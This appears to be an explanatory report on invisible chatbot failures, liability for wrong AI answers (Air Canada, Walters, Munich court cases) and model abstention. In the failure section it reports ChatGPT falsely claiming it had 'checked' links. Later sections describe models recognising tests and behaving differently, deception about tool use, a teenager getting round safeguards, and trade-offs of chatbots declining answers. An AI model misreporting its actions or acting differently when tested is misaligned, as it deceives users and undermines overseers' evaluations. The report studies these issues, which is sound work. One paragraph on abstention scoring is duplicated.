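Developers can also look for failures in the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. These came from WildChat, a public collection from people who used ChatGPT free in return for sharing their chats. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure, such as a wrong answer or a misunderstood request. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. A developer who looked only for complaints and corrections would catch about 12% of them.

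The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain an objection. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. The most common pattern was the user leaving abruptly, which Potts and Sudhof call a "walkaway". Some of these users may have decided never to ask such a question again, but the record of one conversation can't show that.

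For a 2025 master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Eirik Erdal studied users who did object. Erdal narrowed 990,372 WildChat conversations to 97,729 longer English ones without computer code, then searched these for words such as "wrong" in users' messages and for repeated apologies from ChatGPT. The search found 24 conversations in which a user disputed a factual error over several messages. This count doesn't show how often ChatGPT was wrong, because the search could find only errors that users had noticed and challenged.

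Erdal analysed six of the conversations closely. They show how much a user needs to know to object, and how easily a developer could misread what happened:

- One user already knew the number of an asteroid and corrected ChatGPT's version.
- Another asked for a laptop's driver page, opened the links and found that they didn't work. ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked.
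- A third compared ChatGPT's ancient Greek passages with a website and found that they didn't match. After one more wrong passage, this person left without complaining.
- A fourth abandoned a conversation about a court case, started another and eventually pasted in 175 words of correct information. When ChatGPT finally wrote a good paragraph, the user thanked it.

A developer who treated a user's thanks as a sign of success would count the last conversation as successful, even though the user had supplied the facts. ChatGPT's explanation for the broken links would also mislead anyone trying to find the cause.

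People who are more skilled with AI leave much clearer evidence of failure. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models rate the user's skill and look for failures in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. The figures in the second and fourth rows below are products of the paper's published percentages.

| Measure | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any failure | 64% | 24% |
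| Conversations with a clearly visible failure | 38% | 3% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 14% | 21% |

The least skilled users had more invisible failures than the most skilled but far fewer visible ones, so a developer who counted only visible failures would conclude that ChatGPT worked far better for them. The most skilled users had more failures overall partly because their tasks were harder, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Some of the difference in visibility comes from the method, because the AI that rated users' skill counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill, and these also make failures visible.

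### How large is the effect?

Anthropic has described the selection problem in its own data. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic warns that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, success rates in use will overstate what the model can do. The report compares how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before Claude succeeds only half the time:

| Setting | Length of task at 50% success |
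|---|---|
| Fixed software tasks set by METR, a research organisation | 2 hours, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Requests from businesses' own software | 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |

We can't attribute the whole gap to avoidance. The figures from actual use may cover other Claude models besides Sonnet 4.5. People on Claude.ai can break a job into steps and correct mistakes, and their tasks go well beyond software. Claude also judged its own success and estimated how long the tasks would have taken people. Anthropic points out that users may respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks, in which case its success rate might not rise.

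In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among people doing the same narrow kind of task, the gap was about 3 points, so task choice may explain about 2 of the 5 points. This estimate is rough, because the gap was 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for factors such as country and choice of model. People also choose tasks for reasons other than avoiding bad answers. The data leave out people who had stopped using Claude, some of whom may have left because it failed them.

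OpenAI researchers have come closest to measuring what happens when the mix of conversations changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested new models by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to look for misbehaviour. Their forecasts therefore depend on what people chose to ask the older model.

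To isolate this dependence, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 conversations from two periods, one when people were using GPT-5.2 and one when they were using GPT-5.4. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, switching between the two sets of conversations changed the measured rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. Avoidance changes the error rate by a factor of 1.8 in the worked example, so a shift of that size is possible. But they measured misbehaviour such as forbidden content and deception about tool use, not factual errors. The two sets also contained earlier replies from different models, so they differed in more than users' choices.

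The arithmetic behind the selection argument is sound, but nobody seems to have measured how much avoidance lowers a chatbot's error rate in practice. To measure this, researchers could ask volunteers to write down every question they decide not to ask, then put those questions to the chatbot and compare its error rate on them with its error rate on the questions the volunteers did ask.

### Finding failures that users avoid

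Developers can keep testing a model on hard questions even if users avoid them. If they keep giving the model in the example the same 100 hard questions, it will keep getting about 30 wrong. They can then use that result to estimate how often the model would be wrong for any mix of easy and hard questions. Someone who asked equal numbers of each, for example, would get wrong answers 16% of the time.

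Fixed tests have blind spots too, because somebody has to choose the questions. OpenAI built one set from real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, so it can't include anything that users had never asked. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the set correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replayed conversations. Developers therefore have a good reason to use records of real conversations, even though avoidance affects those records.

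Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. A test score based on one try per question can also hide inconsistent answers.

Replaying conversations avoids much of this problem but misses other failures. Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with file attachments, which probably excluded many questions about pictures, where errors are especially common. They also note that a sample of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

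A fall in demand can warn a developer that something is wrong. In the example, the number of hard questions drops by 80%, which would be obvious to anyone tracking topics. Morandi and Viswanathan include an alarm for such changes in their design, but they have not tested it on real conversations. The cause of a fall may be unclear. Anthropic reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Developers would also see no fall if people followed an avoidance rule from the first day they used a chatbot.

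Published warnings can help developers find failures missing from their records if the warnings are specific. For example, Anthropic could repeat Irregular's test of Claude's passwords even if users stopped asking Claude for them. Komando's advice not to ask a chatbot whether breaking news is true gives no example of a wrong answer, so a developer would have nothing to reproduce.

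## Who is responsible when a user was told not to rely on the answer?

Suppose a company tells people not to use its chatbot for medical questions, but someone asks about a medicine, gets a wrong answer and falls ill. People disagree about who should bear the loss, since the user ignored the advice but the company supplied the answer. Critics call such advice burden-shifting, because it leaves users to prevent harm that the system's maker or provider could have prevented. Defenders of the advice reply that users often know things the company can't. Courts have given warnings great weight in one case and almost none in another.

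A person can agree with advice to avoid certain questions and still object to a company using it as a defence. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice, but accuse OpenAI of trying to pass the blame for bad advice to its users. Similarly, pedestrians are wise to look both ways at a crossing where cars must stop, but a driver who fails to stop is still at fault if a pedestrian forgets to look.

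### The case against leaving it to users

In a *Guardian* essay, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be responsible for their mistakes. If companies could avoid that responsibility by using software, they would have a reason beyond lower cost to replace writers, lawyers and doctors.

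They give Google's AI Overviews as an example. Tests in early 2026 found mistakes about 10% of the time, and Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so they calculate that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The true figure is lower because not every search produces a summary, but even if only one in a hundred did, there would be 160 wrong summaries a second.

Their comparison with human professionals supports a narrower rule than they suggest. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis is liable only for harm caused by failing to meet the standard of a reasonably careful doctor. The physicians in Microsoft's study got most of the hardest cases wrong, which alone would not be malpractice. If the law treated a chatbot like a doctor, its provider would pay only for careless errors.

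It can also be unclear whose agent an AI system is. *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?*, on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that Google's summaries represent Google to outsiders, whereas an AI shopping assistant acts for the customer who sends it to buy something. If the customer counts as deploying the assistant, the essay's rule would make the customer responsible for its bad purchases. The post groups an AI doctor advising a patient with Google's summaries, so the objection barely weakens the argument about medical answers.

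Companies assign responsibility to users partly through their usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Eight developers restricted medical advice. Klyman argues that such policies may restrain corporate customers, who worry about legal risk, but are unlikely to change what most individuals do.

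Some users also can't carry out their duties under the policies. A developer can reasonably blame someone who uses a model to spread material that encourages self-harm, but not a person in crisis who turns to the same model for help. Developers can respond by monitoring conversations more closely, which reduces users' privacy. Meta's licences for its Llama models also required users to indemnify the company, so a user had to cover Meta's losses if a third party made a claim over that user's use of a model.

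Another complaint is that companies give users contradictory messages. Diefenbach, Ullrich and colleagues, in *Design for Calibrated Trust in AI*, argue that a chatbot's humanlike design encourages people to talk to it as they would to a person, but when responsibility comes up, they are told to "remember it is only a machine that can make mistakes". They call this a double bind, a term from psychotherapy, and suggest that the motive may be financial, because a chatbot that seems competent attracts customers and the disclaimer leaves those customers to deal with its failures.

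Diefenbach and colleagues compare using AI responsibly with driving responsibly, which requires some idea of speed and braking distance. They doubt that the average user understands chatbots that well. They point out that bollards near a kindergarten work better than a sign asking drivers to slow down. They therefore want designers to make chatbots less humanlike or to mark which statements are uncertain.

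Their paper is a workshop proposal and includes no test of these ideas. Studies show that general disclaimers have weak effects, which supports their point about signs. It is less clear that making chatbots less humanlike would help users, because some may depend on the conversational style.

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) worry that blaming users distracts the public from other remedies. Drawing on research about climate change, they argue that public debate has limited room, and that discussing personal responsibility leaves less of it for product recalls, compensation and better design. They also ask why teenagers can freely use AI companion apps that are misleading enough to need warnings. They accept that users bear some responsibility, but do not think this excuses companies from taking safety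 measures.

### Design first, guards second, warnings last

Safety engineers have an established way to divide this work between makers and users. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to follow three steps "in the order given":

1. Design the machine to remove or reduce risks as far as possible.
2. Take protective measures, such as fitting guards, against the risks that remain.
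3. Inform users of any risks that are still left, and of any training or protective equipment they need.

Warnings come last because they work only if each person sees, remembers and acts on them, while a guard protects even someone who is tired or has never read the manual.

Suppose a chatbot would give 100 people a dangerous answer about a dose. A better model would avoid 60 of those answers, a filter would catch half of the remaining 40, and one person in five would heed a warning. With all three measures, 16 people would act on a dangerous answer, compared with 80 if there were only a warning. The order of the measures doesn't change the total, but it matters because a warning is usually the cheapest, and a manufacturer allowed to start with it might go no further.

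The EU's AI Act sets out almost the same order for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. That classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider's instructions and marketing help to define. OpenAI says its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions. Besides warning users, that statement could help to keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk class, where design has to come first, even though millions of people ask it about their health every day.

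One design measure might have been to make the chatbot ask the man who ate sodium bromide what he wanted the substitute for. A guard might have blocked any answer that suggested eating a poisonous compound. OpenAI's terms were a warning, but nobody knows whether he had read them.

### The case for leaving some of it to users

A saw's maker can predict most of the ways it will injure people because it has one use, but a chatbot's maker knows much less about how people will use it. When someone asks a chatbot what can replace chloride, only that person knows whether they are treating a swimming pool or planning a diet.

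One common principle in law and economics is to make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply responsible for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a medicine is dangerous for people with a certain kidney condition, and 100,000 of the 40 million people who ask a chatbot about health have that condition. Three ways to prevent the harm take very different amounts of time, valued here at Herley's wage of $14.50 an hour:

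| Who spends one minute | Number of people | Value of their time |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks everyone about their kidneys | 40 million | $9.7 million |
| The chatbot asks only people who mention the medicine | 400,000 | $97,000 |
| People with the condition mention it unprompted | 100,000 | $24,000 |

Relying on users is cheapest, but it works only if they know the condition matters. In the British trial, people often left out information the model needed. If most patients would not mention the condition, having the chatbot ask is probably worth the extra $73,000 of people's time. The best division of responsibility therefore depends on what each side knows and how well the company can target its questions.

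A company can't make a general-purpose tool safe for every use, because training has not removed every error. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a weaker reason to excuse the company from reasonable care, since it can still fix errors that users have reported.

Adults may also choose to take risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool", as Maitra and colleagues report. Brenda Leong, who directs a law firm's AI division, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". But people need some idea of how likely a wrong answer is to make an informed choice, and companies' standard warnings don't include that.

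The argument from choice also doesn't apply to people about whom chatbots make false claims. Schneier and Sanders describe the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom a Google AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac has sued in Ontario. Being careful about using AI could not have protected MacIsaac, because the summary appeared when somebody else searched.

The most practical objection to strict liability is that it could remove help that does more good than harm. Suppose a free chatbot gives 950 right answers, worth $10 each to users, and 50 wrong answers that cost users $100 each. Users gain $9,500 and lose $5,000, so they are $4,500 better off. If the company had to pay for every error, it would lose $5,000 and earn nothing from the right answers, so it would probably close the service.

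The company could instead charge $7 an answer. It would then take in $7,000 and pay users $5,000 in compensation for errors, while users would pay $7,000 for answers worth $9,500. Both sides would benefit, but anyone who couldn't afford $7 would lose access. The example leaves out running costs and assumes that users can prove their losses cheaply, which is unlikely for a $100 mistake.

Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. "We're OK with this outcome," they write, because the law does not have to accommodate systems that people can't trust. That is reasonable if users have something better. It is harder to defend to someone whose only alternative to a good chatbot is a less reliable web search. Under a negligence rule, companies would pay only for errors that reasonable care would have prevented. This would preserve more of the useful answers,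 but victims of other errors would have to bear their own losses.

### What the terms of service disclaim

Companies use their terms of service to settle in advance, as far as they can, who is responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined the February 2026 versions of 14 documents covering nine AI tools that programmers use. Some of these documents also govern general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

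| Company | What users accept |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | They "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", with human review where appropriate |
| Anthropic | They use the service "solely at your own risk", and Anthropic's total liability is at most $100 or the amount they paid, whichever is greater |
| Replit | Replit takes no responsibility for accuracy, and they cover any loss that their use causes it |
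| GitHub, for Copilot | They make sure that the AI's suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |

If someone with a free Claude account lost $5,000 because of a wrong answer, a $100 cap on liability would leave them at least $4,900 out of pocket. But courts don't always enforce such terms. In Britain, for example, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from using them to avoid liability for death or injury caused by their own negligence.

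Business customers can get better protection. Treude reports that OpenAI indemnifies some of them against certain claims over ChatGPT's output, unless they disabled or ignored safety features such as citations and filters. Treude also found that companies rarely show users these obligations in the product, so people may see them only when they create an account.

Terms can also make it harder for users to sue. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice. OpenAI can deny there was one by saying ChatGPT doesn't give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, suggested that OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking its terms, but doubted that the terms would be enough to protect the company.

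### An airline that had to pay

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of getting their ticket. The reply also linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

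In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

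Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to double-check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had also phoned the airline that day to ask about the size of the discount, but the call did not reveal the error, and there was no evidence that the representative mentioned applying after the trip.

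The decision mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong, so it doesn't show that a disclaimer would have failed. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. A company that had posted a clear warning and submitted its terms might have done better.

### A developer whose warnings helped

The warnings mattered much more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025, according to the ABA Journal.

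Cason gave three independent reasons, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated disclaimers. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

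Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, "no matter the care it took". Walters also conceded that the false statement had caused no actual damages, so the court had no loss to assign.

The warnings helped OpenAI because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt the answer and because the court counted them among the company's efforts to prevent harm. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that if such disclaimers are always enough, there is little point in bringing these cases. It also notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by.

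Walters had argued that the warnings should count against OpenAI, because a company that constantly reminds people that its output may be false must know that it is spreading falsehoods (Walters, 2025, *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*). The brief compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The court was not persuaded, because OpenAI had also worked to reduce the errors.

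The two cases are a poor test of how much a disclaimer matters, because they differed in many other ways. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares, which Air Canada could easily have checked. Moffatt believed the answer and lost money, while Riehl quickly rejected the accusation and Walters admitted he had lost nothing. OpenAI also presented expert evidence that Walters did not try to rebut, whereas Air Canada offered little evidence.

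Cason's first reason also depended on the reader. A newcomer who had never seen ChatGPT invent anything might have believed the accusation, which would have made the warnings a weaker defence. The defence works best when the reader is already sceptical and least needs a warning.

### A German court's answer to "users can check"

Google relied on a similar argument in Germany and lost, in LG München I (2026), the case that prompted Schneier and Sanders's essay. A Munich publisher and its subsidiary complained about the AI summary that appeared when someone searched Google for the publisher's name and accepted the suggested extra word, "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The summary began with "yes" and linked the publisher to dubious companies and subscription traps. None of the pages it cited connected the publisher with those companies.

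Google argued that users could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The regional court in Munich replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. It compared the AI summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The summary was complete on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

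The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to treat them as unreliable and check every link. The same point applies to any chatbot whose maker advertises the time it saves.

The publisher had complained to Google on 2 February 2026, first by email and then through an online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later but did not check the summary against its sources. On 28 May, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher received no compensation in this ruling for any harm the summary had already done.

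The German case differs from the Georgia case partly because the claimants wanted different things. The German claimant wanted an order to stop a false statement, which does not require proof of fault, while Walters wanted damages and had to prove at least negligence. The Munich ruling is therefore weak evidence of whether a German court would make Google pay damages to a user who relied on a bad summary.

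The ruling may also not last, because it is an interim injunction and Google said it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling in Google's favour four days later. In that case, AI summaries had named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations, but they largely repeated the search results. The court decided that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, concludes that a company takes on more risk the further its AI's answer departs from the sources.

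### Lawyers, and people who can't afford one

Courts have held lawyers responsible for filing material that a chatbot invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. They had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them after the court questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

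The court penalized the lawyers, and OpenAI was not a party to the case. ChatGPT's warnings made little difference, because lawyers have to check their citations even without a reminder. Maitra and colleagues, who generally oppose blaming users, agree that lawyers have rightly faced penalties. The principle of the cheapest precaution is also easy to apply here, since a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and charges clients for that kind of care.

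People who represent themselves in court lack a lawyer's training and often lack access to the same databases. Roberts told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's 2025 wording on legal advice would mainly hurt these people, because they would keep using ChatGPT for it anyway. They would face the same risk of error as before but have a weaker claim against the company if something went wrong.

### Suits over deaths and deception

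Some of the most serious claims against AI companies involve people who could not be expected to weigh a warning. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that product-liability law did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument, which allowed the case to continue but did not decide who was responsible for the death.

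OpenAI also relied on its terms when the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued. According to Schneier, the company argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had got around its safeguards. Both arguments are much harder to accept for a teenager in crisis than for Riehl, who knew the product and was looking for facts about a lawsuit.

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) also filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

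The states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is close to the contradiction that Diefenbach and colleagues describe. If the states can show that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was, a short notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may be a weak defence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. For now these are allegations, and any losses remain with the users and their families.

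Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* also lists product-liability claims and an allegation that OpenAI failed to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction.

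If courts penalise companies for warning too little but rarely for wrong answers, the cheapest response is to publish more warnings on more subjects. Users would then have even more advice to remember, and the answers would be no better. Florida's product-liability claims could give OpenAI a stronger reason to change ChatGPT itself than a claim about missing warnings would.

### The EU's duty to teach

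Lawmakers can also require companies to teach people about AI, but the EU's rule does little for ordinary users. Article 4 of the AI Act took effect in February 2025. It required companies that provide AI systems, and organisations that use them in their work, to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf. A hospital that gave its nurses a chatbot had to prepare them to use it, but OpenAI had no such duty towards a patient who opened ChatGPT at home.

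In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a softer one. The Commission and national governments would encourage companies to train their staff. Neither version requires a chatbot's maker to teach its customers when they can rely on an answer.

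## What can developers do besides telling users to stay away?

Developers can build chatbots that detect risky questions, rather than relying on users to spot them. The chatbot can then decline to answer, mark the doubtful part of its reply or refer the user to a person. Declining would protect people who have never read a list of rules or who don't realise that a question about salt is a medical one. All three methods depend on whether the chatbot can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and whether developers have a reason to let it disclose this.

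### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Developers have little reason to let a model abstain as long as most tests reward guessing. In 2025, OpenAI examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four current tests. It also cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. A model that declines to answer a faulty question gets the same zero as a model with no knowledge of the subject.

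A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. The expected score is 0.6 points when the model is 90% sure and −0.6 when it is 60% sure, so it should abstain in the second case. For a penalty of L points, the threshold is L ÷ (1 + L).

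The penalty can also reverse the ranking of two models. The last two columns below apply it to the results OpenAI published for o4-mini, which almost never abstained, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 24 | 22 |
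| 1 | 50% sure | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −651 | −212 |

With any of these penalties, a model that never answered anything would beat both.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 obscure factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero because they overestimated their chances of being right.

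The team also tested a check that developers could add without retraining the model. The model answers the question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The percentages below follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published for questions that did not mention a penalty.

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
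|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that on important questions. But on a test that counts only right answers, GPT-5's score would drop from 49% to 42%, so a company competing on such tests has a reason to leave the check out. The check also requires the model to run three times instead of once.

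### Can a model tell when it will fail?

The consistency check works only after the model has answered. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failure before the model began its answer. A model produces thousands of internal numbers as it processes a question. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that weighs these numbers, on maths and programming questions for which they already knew whether the model would succeed.

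The probes did clearly better than chance, and usually better than a prediction based on the question's length or vocabulary. But for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, success became harder to predict as the model reasoned for longer and got more maths questions right. The last two columns give the probability that a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

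| Reasoning effort | Questions right | Simple probe | More complex probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Suppose that a developer wants to withhold half of the wrong answers, and that the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. By a rough calculation, the simple probe would also withhold about 1.8 right answers for each wrong one at low effort, and about seven at high effort. The more complex probe would withhold about four at high effort. As a model improves, abstention therefore withholds more right answers for each wrong one, because there are fewer errors and they are harder to pick out.

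Probes of the model's internal numbers also predicted students' difficulty with questions better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for students and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model. A developer who trained a chatbot to hold back on questions that look hard to people would therefore be repeating a mistake users already make, which is to judge what a chatbot will get wrong by what people find hard.

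These results come from small models on questions with checkable answers, and it isn't clear that a probe would do as well on questions about medicine or law. Outsiders can't test probes on ChatGPT or Claude, because only the companies can see those models' internal activity.

A model's rating of how hard a question is turns out to be a poor guide to whether it will answer correctly. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between the ratings and success was only −0.185.

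| Model's difficulty rating | Right on the original problem | Right with the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could recognise the very hardest problems, but among the rest, their ratings did little to predict whether they would succeed. A rule of declining every original problem they rated above 7.5 would have had an error ratio of 1.6, better than almost any avoidance rule for users. But its coverage would have been only 27%, because most of the errors were on problems the models rated as easier.

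The irrelevant details hurt performance most on the problems rated easiest. The models also rated the altered problems as slightly easier than the originals, though the difference was only marginally significant. Ordinary users often include irrelevant details, and participants in the British medical trial had to decide which details to include. A chatbot's rating of a question as easy may therefore be least reliable when the user has given a long account.

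### Do current models abstain on the right questions?

Models released in 2026 vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) put 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science to eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Every question offered the option "I abstain from answering". The questions came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one in which the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. The first two columns of figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the study's combined scores.

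| Model | Right, when a right option existed | Wrong, when a right option existed | Abstained, when a right option existed | Abstained, when none did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol scores much higher than ChatGPT Astra if only accuracy counts. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, Astra would score 25 per 100 questions and Sol −68. If Astra could have done as well as Sol by answering everything, then declining to answer some questions lost it about 24 right answers and prevented 39 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

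The results in the last column are less encouraging, because Astra still chose an option 26% of the time when none was right. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points. The models differed much more in their general willingness to answer than in their response to a question with no right answer. Wilcox and colleagues used AI to generate and check the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

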